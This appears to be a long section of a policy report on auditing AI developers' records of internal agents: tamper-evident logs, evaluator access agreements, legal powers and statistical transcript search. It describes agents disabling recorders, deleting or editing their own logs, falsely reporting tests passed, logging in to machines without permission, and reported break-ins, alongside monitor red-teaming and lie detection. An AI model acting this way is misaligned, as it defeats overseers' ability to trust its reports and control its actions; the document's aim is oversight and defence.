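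Transparency.dev's *Log Failures*, a talk by someone who had run a monitor for nine years, reports that the failures have been innocent mistakes. The precedent is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can detect inconsistent logs, but weaker evidence about how the system handles an operator trying hard to cheat. It also suggests that AI developers will have accidents. The web can lose a log because there are others, and agwa.name counts seven earlier failures that did not affect web users. An AI developer has only one set of records, which its auditors can't retire after a fault. They therefore need to agree on a procedure in advance, such as reporting the fault immediately, bringing in an outside investigator, and starting a new chain while preserving the old one.

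A split view is also a realistic risk for AI developers. A company could show its auditor a history with three incidents and a regulator a history with one. If the auditor and the regulator compare top hashes, which they can do without sharing any transcripts, they will see that the histories differ.

Witnesses can do this comparison automatically. A witness is an outside computer that receives each new top hash, uses the consistency proof to check it against the last one it signed, and signs it only if the two are consistent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 such devices with custodians around the world. Suppose an auditor accepts a top hash only if 10 of the 15 witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting histories would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. Witnesses don't read the records,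 so a developer could use them without revealing secrets. However, one Google team runs all 15 devices, and Transparency.dev wants more independent operators.

### Protecting the machine that writes the log

Hashes show that a record has changed but can't restore the original. If the manager deletes the whole transcript, the auditor can prove that something is missing but not what it was. Write-once storage helps because it prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file until a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for a company's internal audits. An outside auditor should want more, since the developer usually owns the storage account, chooses the settings and could send awkward records somewhere else. At least one other copy should be in an account that the same administrators can't control.

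Signatures make it harder to invent a record. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The program that runs the agent's commands, the network equipment and the system that checks credentials should each sign their own logs with their own keys, on separate machines. The manager would then need all three keys to invent a login that matches across the logs. The keys also need protection. In May 2020 DigiCert (2020) shut down one of its certificate logs because an attacker might have reached the signing key, although it did not believe anyone had misused the key and its other three logs kept running.

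A trusted timestamp makes backdating detectable. The developer sends a hash of the record to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time. Suppose an agent changes a shared setting on Monday without permission, and a colleague writes an approval on Friday and dates it Monday. The earliest timestamp on the approval will be Friday's. *NovaFabric* applies such a timestamp to the complete record of each agent session. A timestamp proves only that the record existed by a certain time, so an approval with no timestamp until Friday could be an honest one filed late. The developer can rule out this explanation by timestamping each entry automatically as it arrives.

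The agents themselves could also tamper with the log. An agent with administrator rights on its own machine could stop the recording software, delete recent entries or send false ones. *Agentic process evidence* therefore requires the log store and the signing key to be out of reach of any tool the agent can call. The agent's machine should be able to send entries to the log writer but not change or delete them there. At a company where AI writes most of the code, an agent may also be able to edit the logging software and change what it records without access to the log itself, so a person should review every change to that software.

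If an agent or an intruder takes control of the log writer, only the entries from before that moment remain reliable, and only if their hashes and a copy of the text are already stored elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat this as a firm limit. Sending hashes and copies out more often only shortens the period before the takeover in which entries are unprotected.

### Unchanged, true and complete

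Hashing protects only the integrity of the records. It does not show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. Suppose the invented company lodges its top hash every hour, and an auditor checks the log in the following month:

| What the auditor receives | What really happened | Result of the hash check |
|---|---|---|
| A 10.20 entry in which the agent reports that all tests passed | The agent ran no tests | Pass |
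| No entry for a model that a researcher ran from a notebook | The model downloaded files from the internet, but no recorder covered the notebook | Pass |
| A transcript without the 15.40 logins | A manager cut them out after the company had lodged the hash | Fail |

The first two passes are correct because the check measures only whether the log has changed, and it has not. A hash chain would have preserved the falsified entries in some 2026 transcripts unchanged.

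Records that a developer describes as "cryptographically verified" may still be incomplete or false. *Agentic process evidence*, whose authors work for a company that sells software for managing such records, states that a valid signature shows neither that a record includes every relevant fact nor that its contents are true. Ojewale and colleagues write that checking the chain shows only that nothing has dropped out of the log since it was stored. Bindschaedler and colleagues can detect a missing batch of entries, but not an event that never reached the recorder. They suggest running the program that passes on tool calls inside secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it. Auditors still have to compare the log with other records to test whether it is complete.

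### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Privacy law may give an employee the right to have her private messages deleted from a transcript. If the chain contained the messages themselves, deleting an entry would break every hash after it. The company can avoid this by storing the text separately and keeping only each record's hash in the chain. When it deletes the text, the hash stays in the chain and all the later hashes still match.

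Write-once storage complicates deletion, because it keeps the text until the set date. The company can get round this by encrypting each record with a separate key and keeping the keys in ordinary storage. Once it destroys a key, nobody can read that record or any backup of it. The keys must be independent. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the software calculates each record's key from a batch key, so destroying one record's key achieves nothing while the batch key still exists. A billion random 32-byte keys would take up only 32 gigabytes.

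The remaining hash can still reveal text that is easy to guess. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, points out that anyone can test guesses against the hash of an email address. Someone with the staff list could identify a record that contained only an employee's name in the same way, by hashing every name on the list. The standard protection is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it and to destroy that number along with the text. Even then, the log may show that a particular person's agent was active at 15.40. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining metadata and the company's retention policy.

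Deletion also gives a dishonest company an excuse. Valsorda warns that losing an original looks the same to a monitor as refusing to show it. A company could destroy the key to a damaging transcript and blame privacy law. Three rules would make this harder:

- The company should hash each message in a transcript separately, so that it can remove one private message and leave the rest open to checking.
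- Every deletion should create a new entry in the log with the record's number, the legal reason and the names of two people who approved it.
- Nobody should be able to destroy keys while a legal hold covers the records.

An auditor can then check how the deletions are distributed. Forty deletions scattered over a year are probably routine, but they need an explanation if they all removed records of one agent's activity on a single afternoon.

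### What an outsider learns from a hash

A properly made top hash reveals nothing about the records beneath it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that the hash can support a proof that a record existed and has not changed, while the sensitive content stays private. The number of records, however, shows roughly how busy the company's agents are. That might be useful to a rival, so the company may want to share the number only with its auditor.

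An outsider who has only the hashes can't tell whether they come from real records. A company could send 32 random bytes every hour for a year, and nobody would notice until someone asked for a record and a proof. Valsorda compares logs without monitoring to backups that nobody has ever tried to restore. The auditor should therefore ask for a few randomly chosen records every month, starting in the first month, and check them against the hashes she holds. She needs a contractual right to see the records to do this.

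## Agreeing what auditors may see and publish

An auditor who wants randomly chosen records every month needs an access agreement, a written contract with the company that sets out what she may see, how she may work and what she may publish. Companies rarely publish these contracts in full, but the parties to several agreements from 2026 have described the main terms.

### Scope, dates and choice of records

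The agreement must specify which models, teams and dates the audit covers. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) explain that they assessed the system as it existed on or before 21 July, although OpenAI was already changing it. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they published a summary in October, according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA. A right to return after, say, three months would let an auditor check such repairs. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer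 hold.

An audit with a narrow scope can also miss misbehaviour that occurs elsewhere. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR would look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run to date. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms that let METR sample the run's transcripts and monitoring records and decide for itself what to look for. This first assessment won't cover misbehaviour in smaller runs.

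The auditor should choose the records from the complete list of sessions. If the invented company picks forty transcripts for its auditor, it can leave out the one with the 15.40 logins. Even an honest company might leave it out, because staff would probably start with the serious incidents, and the engineer on call graded this one as low severity.

It also matters whether the auditor can search the records herself or has to ask for them. If she asks for all logins to colleagues' machines on a certain afternoon, she reveals what she suspects, and an employee decides what counts as a colleague's machine. Each answer might take up a week of a three-week audit. With a read-only account, she could follow the agent from one login to the next in minutes. For records too sensitive for such access, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing them on site to part of the audit team, or having an AI model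 summarise or analyse them. An AI summary is a weak substitute if the company supplies the model and writes its instructions. The auditor should at least write the questions and compare some of the summaries with the originals.

### Staff, models and computing power

Staff can explain things the records leave out. An on-call engineer could tell the auditor why she let an agent continue, but she will probably be less frank with her manager in the room. Rein and Kaufman interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers at OpenAI.

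Some agreements restrict how auditors can use what employees tell them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from one engineer's mistaken remark, but OpenAI could also decline to confirm an accurate one. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

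An auditor who can run the models can find out whether an incident was a fluke. She could put the invented agent back in the same situation a hundred times and count how often it logs in to other people's machines. She needs the exact version of the model, with the same tools and harness, because a public version with different safeguards may behave differently. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved.

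All of this takes computing power, and so does reading the records. By the estimate in Section 2, 30,000 agents might write 130 billion tokens a day. Assuming an AI model can read them for $1 per million tokens, reading a day's text would cost $130,000 and a month's about $3.9 million. An auditor with $40,000 could read about 1% of the month's text. The agreement should fix the auditor's budget in advance, because a company that approves each request for more money can stop a search just as it starts to produce useful findings.

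### Devices and premises

During the OpenAI pilot, the two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Such rules stop a thief from getting the records by stealing an auditor's laptop, but they also stop the auditor from showing a puzzling transcript to a specialist at her own office. The company may also keep her notes when the contract ends, leaving her with nothing to support her findings if it later disputes them. She could leave her working papers with the company and take away only their hash, which would reveal any later changes to them. The agreement should also stop the company from reading her drafts and searches on its laptop.

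### Redactions and the right to mention them

A company's right to redact can cover a short list of categories or everything that isn't already public. The broad version gives the company control over nearly the whole report, because almost everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public. Even a narrow right needs a deadline, since a company can delay a report for months by reviewing it slowly. METR sent the four companies a draft of its Frontier Risk Report one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

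The auditor also needs the right to disclose that the company removed something. CNA reports that the evaluators in the OpenAI pilot did not have this right, although they expected more transparency in future. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed any findings, or how many.

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR explicitly mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it described as a subjective judgment. The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, so a company that disliked its results could have left without the public learning that it had taken part. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few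 redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### Three arrangements from 2026

Anthropic announced the third arrangement in the table on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some of the terms reported here come from press accounts of that announcement, chiefly CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

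| | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI pilot | Anthropic's employee-level access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16 February to 16 March | 21 July to 11 August | Announced 15 October |
| Evaluators | METR, at four developers | One METR and one Redwood researcher | Six METR employees |
| What they could see | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought; non-public information on internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | Source code, the monitors' prompts and settings, internal documents | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those open to Anthropic's own risk assessors |
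| Working conditions | Companies supplied the models and information | Escorted visits; devices stayed on site | Anthropic laptops and office space |
| Company's control over publication | No approval of the whole report; each company could redact its own non-public information or withdraw silently | Public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact; the full 61 pages went only to OpenAI | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
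| Disclosing redactions | Only where METR thought them highly relevant | Not without OpenAI's agreement | Yes, and METR can publicly dispute them |

On paper, Anthropic offers auditors the best terms, but only in the highest of its three tiers, and it chooses who enters each tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

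Press accounts disagree about how the terms of METR's access to Anthropic treat customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. CNA describes them as off limits to METR, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes them as things Anthropic's staff may not share. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, says Anthropic can redact them. This matters because an auditor who can read about the architecture can use it in her conclusions even if she can't publish the details, while one who never sees it has to trust the company's account.

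### The redacted report on Anthropic's research

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

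The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the evidence. METR saw scores for internal models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, counts of code changes, spending on agents and internal documents. It also held about 15 interviews on a wide range of topics, excluding particularly sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and helped analyse it. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive.

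For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had described in October. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

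The right to disclose redactions therefore worked, since readers know how much of the case is hidden. But they can't judge the hidden evidence. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full text of audit reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full text could have asked a second expert to check METR's reasoning without publishing anything useful to a rival.

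A report without redactions may also leave out most of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report from February. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the risk report relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that it only summarised. METR did not check whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out.

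### METR's two proposals

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the investigations into the worst ones, or at least review them in depth.

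In an investigation, researchers would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived anyone, whether copies of the model worked together and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The researchers would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

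For this they would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments in which the agents worked
- interview staff
- search the training data with an AI classifier, for instance to count similar incidents during training

For the most thorough investigations, METR also wants researchers to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts. But nobody can count the earlier incidents if the developer has deleted its training transcripts.

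METR's proposal of 14 October covers assessments of unreleased models more generally. CNA reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In its November report on Anthropic, METR followed part of this approach by disclosing the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

OpenAI's terms have moved in the same direction since its summer pilot. Under the agreement it announced on 16 November, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the project. OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements with Apollo and three other assessors, but argues that they fall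 short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators.

### How much access is enough

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they accept less without checking it and examine the whole organisation.

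AAL-1 matched best practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Employee-level access seems to be a step towards AAL-2, but METR is still far from being able to rule out a hidden set of records.

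The levels don't show which kind of access improves an audit most. Goyal and colleagues tested this in experiments in November 2026, varying three resources: access to the model's internal calculations, the amount of data, and computing power. The auditor in each experiment was a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task, and its size served as the measure of computing power. With the least access, the probe received only the model's answer. More access added the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times.

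| Audit task | Models audited | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More data or a larger probe cut the error by up to 0.10; more access cut it by 0.03 at most |
| Detect a developer reporting the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access mattered most; with the prediction alone, the probe did no better than guessing |
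| Detect a language model's lies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Nearly all the benefit of access to hidden layers came from the first one the probe saw, the layer closest to the output |

These results make sense. A gap between two averages is present in the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more outputs to measure it. To expose a false answer that looks plausible, the auditor needs evidence beyond the answer itself.

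The lie-detection results show that a developer that refuses access to a model's internals could partly, but not fully, compensate by providing more data. The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, the average score was 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it was 0.92 for 100 transcripts and 0.98 for 3,000. However, probes with the most data and access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds. More data often slightly lowered the score on new kinds, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the kind they had trained on.

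Goyal and colleagues did not test logs, though they suggest that researchers could extend the method to them. Their transcripts were single questions and replies, and the classifiers in the other two tasks worked on artificial data with five inputs, so an auditor can't use the results to decide how many agent sessions to request. In the task with the substituted responses, more data did not help when the probe received only the predictions that the developer reported. An auditor who receives only transcripts that the company has selected may be in a similar position, and the network log would probably help her more than another thousand transcripts.

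### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Companies also fear that evaluators who work in their offices could take what they learn to a rival.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry jobs. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information restricted to a group of METR staff. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it. METR's *Updates* list two security incidents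 from 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But an organisation that holds several developers' secrets will attract more attacks.

The hardest disputes concern information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk, such as model architecture. METR concluded in the Frontier Risk Report that monitoring models' written reasoning was likely to work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), crucial support for this came from information about architecture, which showed that the companies' most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If a future model could, a monitor that reads its chain of thought might miss a plan entirely. An auditor therefore needs either to see the architecture or to get a firm answer on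 whether the model can reason at length without writing.

Customer data is easier to exclude, because auditors seldom need it to review internal use. If an agent has worked on customer files, the company can mask their contents and leave the agent's actions visible.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. A company could ask its lawyers to lead every incident investigation and then claim the findings are privileged. But in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. An access agreement can apply this distinction by stating that transcripts, logs and ordinary incident tickets remain open to the auditor even if lawyers lead the investigation.

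### Powers to compel access

A developer can refuse any of these agreements or decline to renew one. After reading METR's redacted report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and he urged Congress to obtain the full version. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and the US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when it investigates a company. Both usually act after something has gone wrong.

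The European Commission has had standing powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

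Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

It is less clear whether these powers extend to the records of internal agents, which Articles 91 and 92 don't mention. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could argue that it needs internal transcripts to check whether a provider has done this. That argument is much weaker for a model the provider never places on the EU market. Articles 91 and 92 also don't mention entering a provider's premises or compelling its staff to give interviews, so the AI Office would depend heavily on knowing which records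 to request.

The AI Office also has less freedom to publish than METR might expect under a good contract. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains under the Act. The AI Office might get to read the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but it would generally have to keep that evidence from the public.

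## Searching the records and testing whether they are complete

Suppose an auditor gets everything she asked for in her access agreement: a read-only account, a computing budget and ten million transcripts from the past quarter. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take her about 800 years of full-time work, so she has to search them and estimate how much the search missed. She also has to find out whether any transcripts are missing.

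A sensible order of work is:

1. Fix the question, and write down what counts as a case.
2. List all the records that could contain one.
3. Draw a random sample and read it.
4. Search everything with keywords, then with AI models.
5. Read the flagged transcripts by hand.
6. Estimate how many cases the search missed.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar order and warns against skipping the early reading. In its example, AI models did surprisingly badly on a set of hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the models had often refused to carry out important steps. They had set out to check whether the test worked properly, and they knew to search for refusals only after this reading.

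### Defining a case and the population

An auditor needs a question specific enough to search for, such as whether any agent logged in to a machine without permission between 1 July and 30 September. "Did any agents misbehave?" is too vague. Even with the specific question, the auditor still has to decide whether a failed attempt counts, and how to classify a login when the agent's owner had permission but the agent didn't.

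Borderline cases cause much of the disagreement between reviewers. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used AI models to look for faults in tests of AI agents, and graded each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a fault) to 3 (a clear fault that affected the result). People usually gave ambiguous transcripts a 1, while the models often graded them higher.

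The population is the full set of records that the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. A company can easily miss part of it, as Anthropic did when it searched for break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the three break-ins described in Section 1, after Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In a later post, Anthropic explained that it had relied on AI agents for the search in order to disclose quickly, and that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

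The inventory of routes from Section 2 is the best starting point for defining the population. The auditor should also keep unfinished sessions, because a session that crashed or that a monitor stopped is more likely than most to contain something important. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs from their example, which makes sense when the aim is to compare test scores.

### What a random sample can rule out

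If a fraction *p* of the transcripts contain a case, a randomly chosen transcript is clean with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the auditor sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

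*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

| Random transcripts read, all clean | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases that ten million transcripts could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The total number of transcripts hardly affects the upper bound on the rate, provided the sample is a small part of that total. If an auditor finds no cases in a sample of 3,000, she can rule out rates above about 0.1%, whether the company has ten million transcripts or a billion. If she finds one case, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

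The sample has to be random, so the auditor should draw it from the complete list of sessions, using random numbers the company could not have predicted. If she saves time by picking 30 teams and reading 100 transcripts from each, the formula no longer works, because transcripts from the same team tend to be similar.

The formula also assumes that the reader never overlooks a case. If she notices only a share *s* of the cases, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *s*). Consistent with this formula, Mohl and colleagues calculated that ruling out a fault rate above 5% would take about 75 clean transcripts if human readers caught 80% of the faults, and about 120 if an AI model caught 50%.

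Random samples work well for measuring common faults. Suppose 2% of approvals don't record what the approver saw. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 of these, enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point.

Break-ins are much rarer. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its first search, which covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six of them, or about 0.004%. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of the six, and Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts for a 95% chance. Rare cases therefore need a targeted search, but the random sample is still worth reading because it can turn up problems that nobody thought to search for.

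### Keywords and classifiers

A keyword search works best on text with a fixed form, such as machine names, commands, file paths and error messages. The auditor of the invented company could list every login command in the tool-call log and filter out those aimed at machines the agent had permission to use. The 15.40 logins would be among the few left, so she could find them without an AI model.

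Keyword searches work less well for behaviour that agents can express in many ways. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

A classifier can catch more of these. Here, the classifier is usually an AI model that reads each transcript and decides whether to flag it, using written instructions. Dubois and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of grading it, so the instructions have to make its job clear. They also recommend splitting long transcripts, because models tend to overlook things in the middle, and making the classifier cite the passage behind each flag, because models sometimes report things that aren't there. Anyone who switches models has to test the whole setup again.

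Models sometimes favour their own writing, or that of similar models. An auditor who uses an OpenAI model to review OpenAI's agents should therefore run another developer's model over at least part of the records. OpenAI probably wouldn't let her send its transcripts to a competitor, but she could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on OpenAI's machines.

### Why most flags are false alarms

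Suppose 100 of the ten million transcripts contain an unauthorised login. The classifier has a recall of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the true cases. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other transcripts.

True cases flagged: 100 × 80% = 80

False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 10,000

Total flags: about 10,080

Only one flag in 126 is a true case, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of the transcripts correctly. Clean transcripts are so much more common than true cases that a tiny error rate produces thousands of false alarms. Reviewing every flagged transcript at ten minutes each would take 1,680 hours, or most of a working year.

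The auditor can have a second, more careful classifier read only the flagged transcripts. Assume that it keeps 90% of the true cases and 2% of the false alarms. The table compares the classifier above with a looser one that flags more at the first stage:

| | Strict first stage | Loose first stage |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage recall | 80% | 95% |
| First-stage false-alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Flags after first stage | 10,080 | about 100,100 |
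| Flags after second stage | 272 | about 2,090 |
| True cases among them | 72 | about 86 |
| Time to read them by hand | 45 hours | about 350 hours |

The second stage cuts the reading from most of a year to about a week, but it also drops eight true cases. It can't recover the 20 cases that the strict first stage missed, so the first stage should be as loose as the budget allows.

The 2% figure may be optimistic, because a second classifier is more likely to misclassify the transcripts that the first one misclassified. A second classifier helps most if it has information that the first one lacked. In one set of tests, the classifiers that Mohl and colleagues built labelled missing software as a fault, because they lacked the information that the test's designers had left it out on purpose. A classifier that looks for unauthorised logins could make a similar mistake unless it has access to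 the list of permissions.

People should read whatever remains, along with the messages before and after the suspicious passage. Dubois and colleagues recommend that human graders ideally not know the classifier's verdict, and that several graders assess questions that call for judgment.

### Estimating what the search missed

Reading the flagged transcripts shows how many were flagged correctly. To estimate recall, the auditor also has to read transcripts that the classifier didn't flag. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each set of tests, and weighted each by the number it represented. If they read 25 of 1,000 unflagged transcripts, for example, each one counted as 40.

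This works much less well when cases are very rare. Suppose the auditor uses the strict classifier with no second stage, confirms 80 cases, then reads 3,000 random transcripts from the 9,989,920 that the classifier didn't flag and finds no more cases. By the rule of three, the unflagged transcripts could still contain up to about 10,000 cases, so recall could be anywhere from under 1% to 100%.

She can learn more if the classifier gives each transcript a score instead of a yes or no. The missed cases probably scored just below the cut-off, so she could read a random 2,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts. Finding two cases, for example, would suggest about 20 among those 20,000, and a recall of about 80%. But with only two finds, the true number could be from about 2 to 72, which means a recall between 53% and 97%. This estimate also leaves out any cases with low scores,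 such as a kind of login that the instructions didn't describe.

Mohl and colleagues wanted 100 confirmed cases of a fault for each estimate of recall, which would give a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points for a classifier that catches 85% of cases. They had trouble reaching 100 even though they deliberately read extra flagged transcripts. If one transcript in ten contains the fault, finding 100 cases means checking about 1,000 transcripts by hand. If only one in 100,000 does, an auditor would have to check about ten million.

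### The price of reading everything

An AI model could read every transcript in full. Section 2 estimated that 30,000 agents might write 130 billion tokens a day. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At that speed:

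130 billion tokens ÷ 400 million tokens a minute = 325 minutes, or about 5.4 hours

At the investigators' original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, the same job would take 54 hours.

The cost of reading the text depends on the model used. Section 4 used a price of $1 per million tokens for a single reading. At $2, which allows for the model's own reasoning and explanations, reading one day's text would cost about $260,000, and a year's about $95 million. METR estimates that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which would pay for reading about a day and a half of this text. For comparison, OpenAI's heaviest individual user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

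These figures cover only what the agents write. If the agents read ten tokens for each one they write, and the auditor also checks the files and web pages they read, the total rises to 1.43 trillion tokens a day. Reviewing one day's tokens would cost about $2.9 million and take 60 hours, so the review would fall further behind every day.

A developer could afford to have a model read everything its agents write. Model companies usually charge several times more for text a model writes than for text it reads, so one reading would cost only a fraction of the original work. An outside auditor with a fixed budget has to be more selective. She could search all the records for keywords, run a cheap classifier on every tool call, and pay for full readings only of flagged sessions and a random sample.

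### How reliably models review transcripts

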